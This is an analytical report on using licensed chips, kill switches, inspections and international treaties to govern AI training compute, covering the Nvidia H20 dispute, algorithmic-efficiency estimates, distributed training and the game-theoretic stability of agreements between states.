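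Nonce-based designs prevent custodians from storing signed files, but custodians can still accumulate permission to compute on the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each new licence adds to the chip's existing allowance. Computing reduces the allowance, and switching the chip off erases it. A custodian could therefore build up a reserve by leaving chips switched on but idle and continuing to request licences. To prevent stockpiling, the issuer would have to compare requests with reported use, or the vendor would have to build in a maximum allowance.

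### The price of short licences

A refusal and a broken connection have the same effect on a chip, because in both cases no licence arrives. Any site that can keep running for ten days without contact can therefore also train for ten days after a refusal.

Suppose the issuer renews weekly licences when three days remain. The site can always keep running through a three-day outage. But if the issuer decides to stop the site just after a renewal, the chips have ten days left, enough for 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Renewing later would reduce that figure but leave less time for repairs.

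An outage at the licence issuer would be expensive if it outlasted the chips' licences. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them depended on one issuer, such an outage would cost about $750 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, not counting the harm to people who rely on services that run on the chips.

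An attacker might cause such a failure on purpose, by destroying every copy of the signing key or cutting the network. The remedies in *Embedded Off-Switches* (backup keys, longer licences, and delivery by satellite or courier) all have limits:

- Every backup key is another target for thieves, and a longer licence only gives the issuer more time to restore a backup.
- With nonces, a courier has to make a round trip, carrying the chips' requests to the issuer and the licences back. If each leg takes a day, a one-day licence will run out before its replacement arrives.
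- Long licences don't help if a storm cuts both the power and the network, because a restart erases the allowance. Stored licences, where the design permits them, would help, but they also delay a revocation.

The issuer could ease the trade-off by giving shorter licences to larger clusters. A thousand chips with 91-day licences can perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP before they need renewal, which is less than 100,000 chips perform in a day. Small users could then have long licences and few interruptions, while the largest clusters renewed every few days. The issuer would need to check that one developer was not posing as a hundred small users.

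### What a simple licence can single out

Because each licence names one chip, an issuer can stop one company or one building without affecting others, but it can't stop only one kind of work. Petrie chose a plain on/off switch because it was quicker to build, and left finer controls to a later firmware update.

Suppose a company trains a model on 60,000 of its chips and serves customers with the other 40,000. The issuer wants to end the training, so it stops renewing the licences for the 60,000. The company can move the training to the 40,000 chips that still have licences. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 72 days instead of 48, and the customers would lose their service. To be sure of ending the training, the issuer would have to stop all 100,000 chips.

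A licence that blocked only training would need some of the workload checks that more complex designs promise. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Another useful signal is the share of a job's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic step of matrix multiplication. But these results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their work.

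Even 95 per cent accuracy would be too low for an automatic shutdown. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training, the rest are other work such as climate models and molecular simulations, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It would catch 19 of the 20 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 of the others, so 72 per cent of its alarms would be false. That could be acceptable if an alarm only led to a phone call from an inspector.

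### Chips without a licence check

An issuer can withdraw the right to use today's chips only if their owners install a licence check, such as Petrie's firmware update. Governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and vendors could make the warranty depend on it. But according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, many chips already in use lack the firmware needed for such an update, and this gap will probably last as long as those chips do. Owners who plan to break the rules are also the least likely to install the update.

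The gap would shrink as a share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and no chips wore out, chips sold before licensing began would make up 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power a year later, 16 per cent after two years and 6 per cent after three.

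The old chips would remain a large resource in absolute terms. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 157,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. Each year of delay before licensing starts also multiplies the unlicensed stock by about 2.5. These chips are probably the largest gap in the scheme in its first few years, though inspections and conditions on cloud companies could cover part of it.

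Chips from vendors outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. Huawei already sells a 384-chip system with about the same peak speed as 233 H100s. Experts disagree about how far behind China is. Ansari cites one assessment that its chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, and another that its latest chips are approaching recent Western designs.

Licensing could speed up China's progress, because buyers would have a new reason to choose chips that no foreign government can stop. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by encouraging the rival to innovate. Even very short licences give the issuer no control over a country that can make enough of its own chips.

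### Models that already exist

Withdrawing a licence doesn't delete anything. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a run stopped 60 per cent of the way through leaves behind a partly trained model. The developer could copy it to unlicensed chips and continue training there, more slowly.

Using a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has published the weights. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new purposes, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is under 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 unlicensed H100s could perform in about a month. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, so one finished model reduces the compute needed for the next.

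Running models is getting cheaper too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions with open-weight models falls about 3.2-fold a year, not counting cheaper hardware. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

Revoking the right to use chips is most useful before a model is finished. After that, it can still limit how many copies the developer runs on licensed chips if the weights are private, but it loses most of its value once the weights are public.

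### Algorithms that need less compute

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure of this improvement, the *compute efficiency gain*. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of two and gives developers twice as much "effective compute" on the same chips.

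*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes two consequences. Developers could train dangerous models on monitored clusters without reaching the compute threshold, so regulators would have to lower it. Eventually, developers could also train such models on small, unmonitored clusters.

How soon this happens depends on how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls, and researchers disagree about that rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from 231 language models that it halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) obtained direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but considered them unreliable.

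One of the highest estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. It measures how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability has fallen. The estimate is 60-fold a year if the analyst weights the levels by judgement, but 16-fold if the analyst takes the median.

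These estimates may exaggerate the gains for small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the 2024 estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain over the 11 years. They removed recent improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. The gains they measured and those reported by other researchers together account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

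Much of the remaining gain appeared only with more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier training is a long extrapolation.

The table shows how long it would be, at four rates of progress, before 1,000 chips could do as much in a given time as 100,000 of the same chips can do today.

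| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Upper limit for small-scale training in Gundlach and colleagues | 11 years |
| 3-fold | A common round figure, close to the 2024 estimate | 4 years |
| 10-fold | Median of the direct estimates in Ho and colleagues | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted estimate | 13 months |

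A licence scheme could delay the spread of a dangerous ability for several years at a rate of 3-fold a year or less, but at 60-fold it would hardly have time to start, because redesigned chips are years away.

The slow rate in the first row might not last under a licensing scheme. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to huge runs because compute kept growing. If a long-term limit stopped that growth, they might focus on getting more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

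An issuer can respond by signing smaller allowances at the next renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel revise the limits regularly, and lower them when a model reaches a given test score with less compute than the previous best. But Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to stop dangerous small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Smaller allowances also would not affect chips that need no licence, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored hardware has to start large or keep growing.

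### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can also train a model on computers that exchange updates over the ordinary internet from different places. The largest such runs are still small compared with frontier training.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of its publication in March 2026. Anyone could join, and the participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The cluster of 100,000 chips at the start of this section could do the same amount of work in a little over three hours.

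Each participant in that run was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, so these were not home computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used mostly consumer graphics cards, which a licence scheme for data-centre chips would not cover. Their 330 contributor machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, at 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in a single cluster. The run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the 100,000 chips could perform in 13 minutes.

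In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up before 2030. Developers can probably overcome slow connections, but volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Training on 10,000 separate machines might also take six times as much computation as training in one place.

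However, a network can matter without reaching the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold.

Large companies that spread training over several sites to get enough electricity are easier to control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across a dozen huge data centres. Those sites would be easy to find, and an issuer could stop the run by refusing to renew their licences.

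Spreading chips across many sites weakens rules about clusters more than it weakens licences on chips. A site with 16 accelerators may be too small to register, but if all 16 need licences, withdrawing those licences stops them wherever they are. The danger is a training run spread across many sites using chips that need no licence. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule, although the cost rises steeply towards 10^26 FLOP. That finding is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The developer would also need many people to buy, install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report the project.

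## Why would companies and states accept chips that others can disable?

A licence scheme controls only chips that contain a licence check, so it depends on companies buying those chips and governments allowing their import. Any buyer would choose an accelerator that nobody else can disable over an otherwise equal one that others can. Buyers will therefore choose the restricted chip only if it offers something extra or the unrestricted one is unavailable.

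### What a buyer gets in return

The main incentive is access to chips, since a company in a country under export controls may have to choose between a restricted Nvidia chip and none. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEG-like hardware to spread because of export controls and because developers want to protect their models from theft. In their scenario, developers first pay for better security in their own data centres. Governments then require the same hardware in riskier countries, which lets vendors sell chips there. Only later do states use it in international agreements.

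The first of those forces, government requirements, has weakened since they wrote in April 2025. Their example was the AI Diffusion Framework, which from 2026 would have required some foreign data centres to protect frontier models even from employees with physical access to the machines. The framework has since been abandoned.

Protection against theft is still a good reason to buy a sealed chip, but it does not explain why a buyer would let a foreign regulator decide whether the chip runs. A flexHEG could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only other approved devices could run them. A developer could then place its model in a foreign data centre without the host being able to copy it, and the host country could get private access that the developer could not later withdraw. A buyer can have this protection without an outside issuer.

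The cost of that dependence varies greatly between buyers. Suppose a buyer expects to use a chip for five years, and each year sees a 5 per cent chance that the issuer will stop it for good. If the stop comes at the start of a year, the expected use is:

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ ≈ 4.3 years

The chip is worth 14 per cent less to this buyer than an unrestricted one. A cloud company in a close ally of the issuer might put the yearly risk at 1 per cent and lose only 3 per cent of the value. A company that put the risk at 20 per cent would lose 46 per cent, and would do better with a domestic chip that offered 55 per cent of the performance for the same price. These figures exclude the harm a sudden stop would do to the buyer's customers.

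Licensing would therefore lose a vendor few sales in friendly countries but many in hostile ones, and the losses would grow as rival chips improved.

### The dispute over the H20

In 2025, Chinese officials accused Nvidia of selling chips that others could disable. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20, an AI chip it sold to Chinese customers. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for location tracking and remote shutdown were mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence.

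An Nvidia spokesperson denied the accusation, telling the Associated Press that the company's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports Chinese commentators' view that a proven backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide.

Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., also answered the American side of the argument, writing in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He objected to built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes Nvidia as calling such a control "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". According to TweakTown's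 *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia also warned of lost trust and harm to the US economy, and said it preferred software features that the user controls.

The statements don't settle whether the H20 had a hidden function. The accusation was based on unnamed experts' claims about Nvidia's technology in general, and customers can't easily check the denial because they can't inspect every circuit and line of firmware.

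Reber's security argument applies only partly to offline licensing. The licence check is public, and a hacker has no "off" command to send, but an attacker who destroyed the issuer's keys could still stop many customers' chips at once. The argument about trust applies in full, because a US-issued licence would openly give Washington the power that Chinese officials suspected Nvidia of hiding.

Nvidia has since moved further on location checks than on remote disabling. It is requiring some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which can monitor a chip but not disable it. It has also repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Despite the accusation, Nvidia was still selling in China in the autumn of 2026.

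The Chinese regulator and some participants in the American debate raised tracking and shutdown together. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the Chip Security Act of May 2025 as a tracking bill that left open the possibility of remote kill switches. Tracking and shutdown are very different for a buyer, because a chip that fails a location check keeps working. That difference disappears if an issuer requires the chip to pass the check before granting its next licence.

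### Five ways for states to bind themselves

One reason to accept limits applies to governments but not to companies: a government's rivals may accept the same limits in return. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Such a state might attack while it still has its military advantage, but a lasting say in how others use AI would make waiting less dangerous.

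The leading state would rather offer less, such as a promise not to build weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy the others for long. By the time someone thought of a weapon that the promise didn't cover, the lagging states would be too far behind to bargain.

Four proposals, one of them in two versions, divide custody and authorisation in different ways.

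| Proposal | Who holds the chips | Who authorises their use | If a state withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause button" | Their present operators | A national regulator or treaty body, by offline licence | A treaty body could refuse renewals |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Operators in member states | National regulators, under international safeguards | It can't import new advanced chips |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Their present owners, in monitored sites | US and Chinese inspectors, for medium-sized training runs | It must give up or disable its clusters |
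| FlexHEG, verification only | Their present operators | Nobody outside the state | The others see this and stop complying too |
| FlexHEG, enforced rules | Their present operators | The states that sign the rules | Its existing chips stay bound |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, whose lead author is Ananthi Al Ramiah, proposes the pause button. License renewals could be automatic in normal times, and the authority would refuse them if, say, a chip moved to a prohibited country or new export controls applied. The choice of authority matters more than the paper's wording suggests. If each national regulator licenses the chips on its own territory, a government that leaves the treaty keeps its regulator and can go on signing licenses. Only a treaty body that holds the signing keys could pause a whole country's chips.

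Belfield instead proposes using trade as the incentive. Only countries whose regulation of frontier AI met international standards could buy the newest chips. This would require cooperation from just a handful of states, because many steps in making these chips depend on a single company. By comparison, each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield concedes that such an agreement would divide the world into states allowed to have advanced chips and states that are not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China might see it as another hostile measure, though Belfield argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which the export controls of the time did not.

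The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both a US inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site. The core plan does not include licences that chips check, but the draft mentions them as one option for making withdrawal harder. It also mentions remote deactivation as one possible method of enforcement.

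States could choose between two versions of flexHEGs. In the verification-only version, the chips can run any workload but produce signed evidence of what they have done. In the other version, the chips block work that breaks an agreed ruleset, which no state can change alone.

Both versions require rivals to trust the same hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. They also suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them secure. They would not have each bloc build the other's processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

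### Would an agreement hold?

Critics argue that any such agreement would collapse because the first state to cheat would gain too much. Aarne and Petrie examine this argument with a simple game in an appendix to their report. Two blocs have an agreement, and each decides whether to keep it or secretly break it. If one bloc cheats, the other abandons the agreement once it finds out, and the two race to dominate AI.

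Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *w*. There is a chance *d* that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over the AI. If it doesn't, the side that cheated first has a chance *p* of winning. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. The value of cheating is therefore:

*w* × (1 − *d*) × *p*

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1 for both sides. Aarne and Petrie's example assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. At those limits, the agreement holds if:

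*p* < 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 74 per cent

So a state would cheat only if it thought moving first gave it at least about a three-in-four chance of winning. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Every limit in the bottom row is below 50 per cent, so a state would cheat even if moving first gave it no advantage.

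Some of the published statements about the model don't match its formula. The summary by Petrie and colleagues gives the limit as 75 per cent, but cheating is already worth slightly more than 1 at that level. The appendix also states that an agreement is stable whatever the cheater's odds if *d* is greater than 1 ÷ *w*, but the correct condition is *d* greater than 1 − 1 ÷ *w*. When winning is worth 1.5, this correction favours the agreement, because a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough, rather than 67 per cent.

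Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might still join the agreement, but under their example values it would stay out. Racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that state, compared with 1 for joining. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8 per cent more.

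### How good are the assumptions?

The example values are guesses. Aarne and Petrie base the 10 per cent risk on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. The value of winning is even less certain. They estimate that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and the agreement often fails in that range. A value of 1.5 assumes that governments care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

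The model also gives losing the race the same value as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the limit on *p* would fall from 74 to 65 per cent, because a failed gamble would be less damaging.

An agreement that passes the stability test can still fail through mistrust, because the test assumes each side expects the other to comply. Suppose the first to cheat has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each side has a 50 per cent chance if both cheat at once. With the other example values unchanged, a state does better by cheating if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival is about to cheat. If cheating first gives only a 60 per cent chance of winning, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. Reducing the cheater's advantage therefore deters cheating and also makes each side less likely to cheat out of fear when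 the evidence about the other is unclear.

That advantage depends mainly on how soon the other side notices. If each month of undetected cheating added five percentage points to a 50 per cent chance of winning, the cheater would reach the 74 per cent limit in just under five months, or the 65 per cent limit in three.

Experience with export enforcement so far is discouraging. US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, in 2024 and had announced no charges by late November 2026. Inspectors under a treaty would have more information than export officials do, but they would face a government trying to hide its work. Registered chips can send signed evidence almost immediately, but a secret cluster may produce no evidence at all.

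The MIRI researchers' draft would let a member request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But every member of the governing council would have to consent, and the council would start with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would keep using their own intelligence services, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but suspicion falls short of the quick, clear detection that the model assumes.

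Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable than enforced rules if detection is fast. Once one side breaks a verification-only agreement, the other can immediately use its own unrestricted chips. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls could use its chips freely while its rival's were still locked. This lead would be especially large if a software flaw unlocked many devices at once.

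With verification alone, both sides would have large numbers of chips ready to run whatever the agreement had banned, so if it broke down, a race could start almost overnight. Aarne and Petrie think this would make the agreement too dangerous only if a state could gain a decisive lead within hours, which they found implausible in 2025.

### How a state could leave

A state that makes its own AI chips can leave any of these schemes by making chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie accept this but argue that enforced rules would at least make leaving gradual, because the old chips would still be bound by them while factories produced new ones.

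Even a gradual buildup may take only a few months. If a state could make 50,000 unlicensed chips a month, each as fast as an H100, it would have 100,000 after two months. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in the next 29 days. The other members would have about three months to notice and respond, or less if the state had stockpiled chips beforehand.

A country without chip factories would find it much harder to withdraw from the treaty, because it could not replace the chips that its former partners had stopped licensing. The treaty would therefore bind Malaysia more tightly than the United States or China. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. That would make the obligations more equal, but governments that have spent heavily on their own chip industries would have to give up the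 independence they sought.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting this capacity in advance. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, which last only a few years. They would need the governing council's unanimous approval to sell chipmaking machines, because a country might otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap the number of chips made each year.

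A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would help the others remove its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or destroy them under supervision. A government would therefore have to give up this hardware just as it decided that the agreement no longer served it. The MIRI researchers recognise this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. As a last resort, they would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any state that appeared to be building superintelligence, even after it had left the agreement.

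They mention three ways to make withdrawal less attractive:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, which would shut them off permanently.
- New chips could require continuing approval from several states, which would stop licensing those of a country that left.
- States could keep important clusters in third countries, where others could seize them.

Expiring licences have an advantage over kill switches in a crisis because states can renew an expired licence after negotiating. A government that feared a permanent shutdown might use its own kill switch first, and a mistaken shutdown would destroy the hardware's value.

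Under Belfield's agreement, a state that left would fall behind gradually. It would keep its chips, but its share of the world's AI computing power would shrink as others bought more and better ones. That would matter to a country hoping to compete in AI for a decade, but would hardly deter one that expected to finish a decisive project within a year.

### Controls on general-purpose machines

People who reject these controls on civil-liberties grounds object mainly to any authority deciding what computations others may perform, and less to which government holds the keys. GPUs are general-purpose machines, and Reber's list of their uses includes medical scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar systems and game consoles. A mechanism that can block dangerous AI training could also block a banned encryption program or a newspaper's data analysis if its issuer changed the rules.

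One reply is that very few chips would need the controls. Belfield estimates that about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Aarne and Petrie would restrict enforcement to specialised AI hardware and exclude personal communication devices. They also argue that verification alone gives governments no new power to coerce, because users know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse. That protection is weak if a user who refuses loses its next licence or shipment of chips.

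Better algorithms make it harder to keep the scope of monitoring narrow. The draft treaty would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s. The shorter version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop to a single H100 in about two and a half years, and eventually to ordinary computers. The MIRI researchers say that monitoring people's own computers would be morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

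The proposed solution is to restrict research so that algorithms improve more slowly. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. This would avoid inspections of home computers, but many people would consider limits on what scientists may say a greater loss of liberty than those inspections.

The researchers admit that their agreement could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they say, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, with little public oversight. They propose to reduce the risk of abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

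The strength of this argument depends on whether superintelligence is a real and near danger. If it is, temporary limits on a small class of machines may threaten freedom less than superintelligence would. Someone who doubts the danger would see the limits as a permanent system of control built to address a speculative risk. Petrie and colleagues argue more modestly that governments that come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology will impose some oversight anyway, and that well-designed hardware could make it less intrusive.

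### Gathering the chips in monitored sites

States could avoid much of the argument over kill switches by placing chips where inspectors can watch them. The MIRI researchers chose this for their main plan because it works with existing hardware. They rejected remote checks for now because an owner can refuse to update a chip's firmware, and nobody can inspect a chip whose location is unknown.

Within 120 days, each member would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they were, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger building and connect to them remotely. If inspectors could not determine what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

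| | Licensed chips | Monitored sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | New or updated chips | Existing chips |
| How use stops | The licence runs out | Someone on site cuts the power |
| Main weakness | Tampering and unlicensed chips | Hidden sites and expelled inspectors |
| Main burden on the owner | Depends on regular renewals | Admits inspectors and may have to move |

Hidden sites are the hardest part. The researchers expect authorities to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, so missing one cluster of that size matters little, but missing hundreds that work together would matter a great deal.

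Governments might accept inspectors more readily than foreign control over licences, because the host country could send the inspectors home and keep running its chips. Inspections would therefore give other states less assurance than licensing. Without renewal, licensed chips would stop within days unless someone had broken the licence check.

Gathering chips also makes them easier to attack. The MIRI researchers count this as an advantage, because states would be less likely to cheat if others could disable their data centres. Under this plan, a government that refused licensing because it didn't want other states to be able to switch off its chips would still have to put them in known buildings that those states could bomb.
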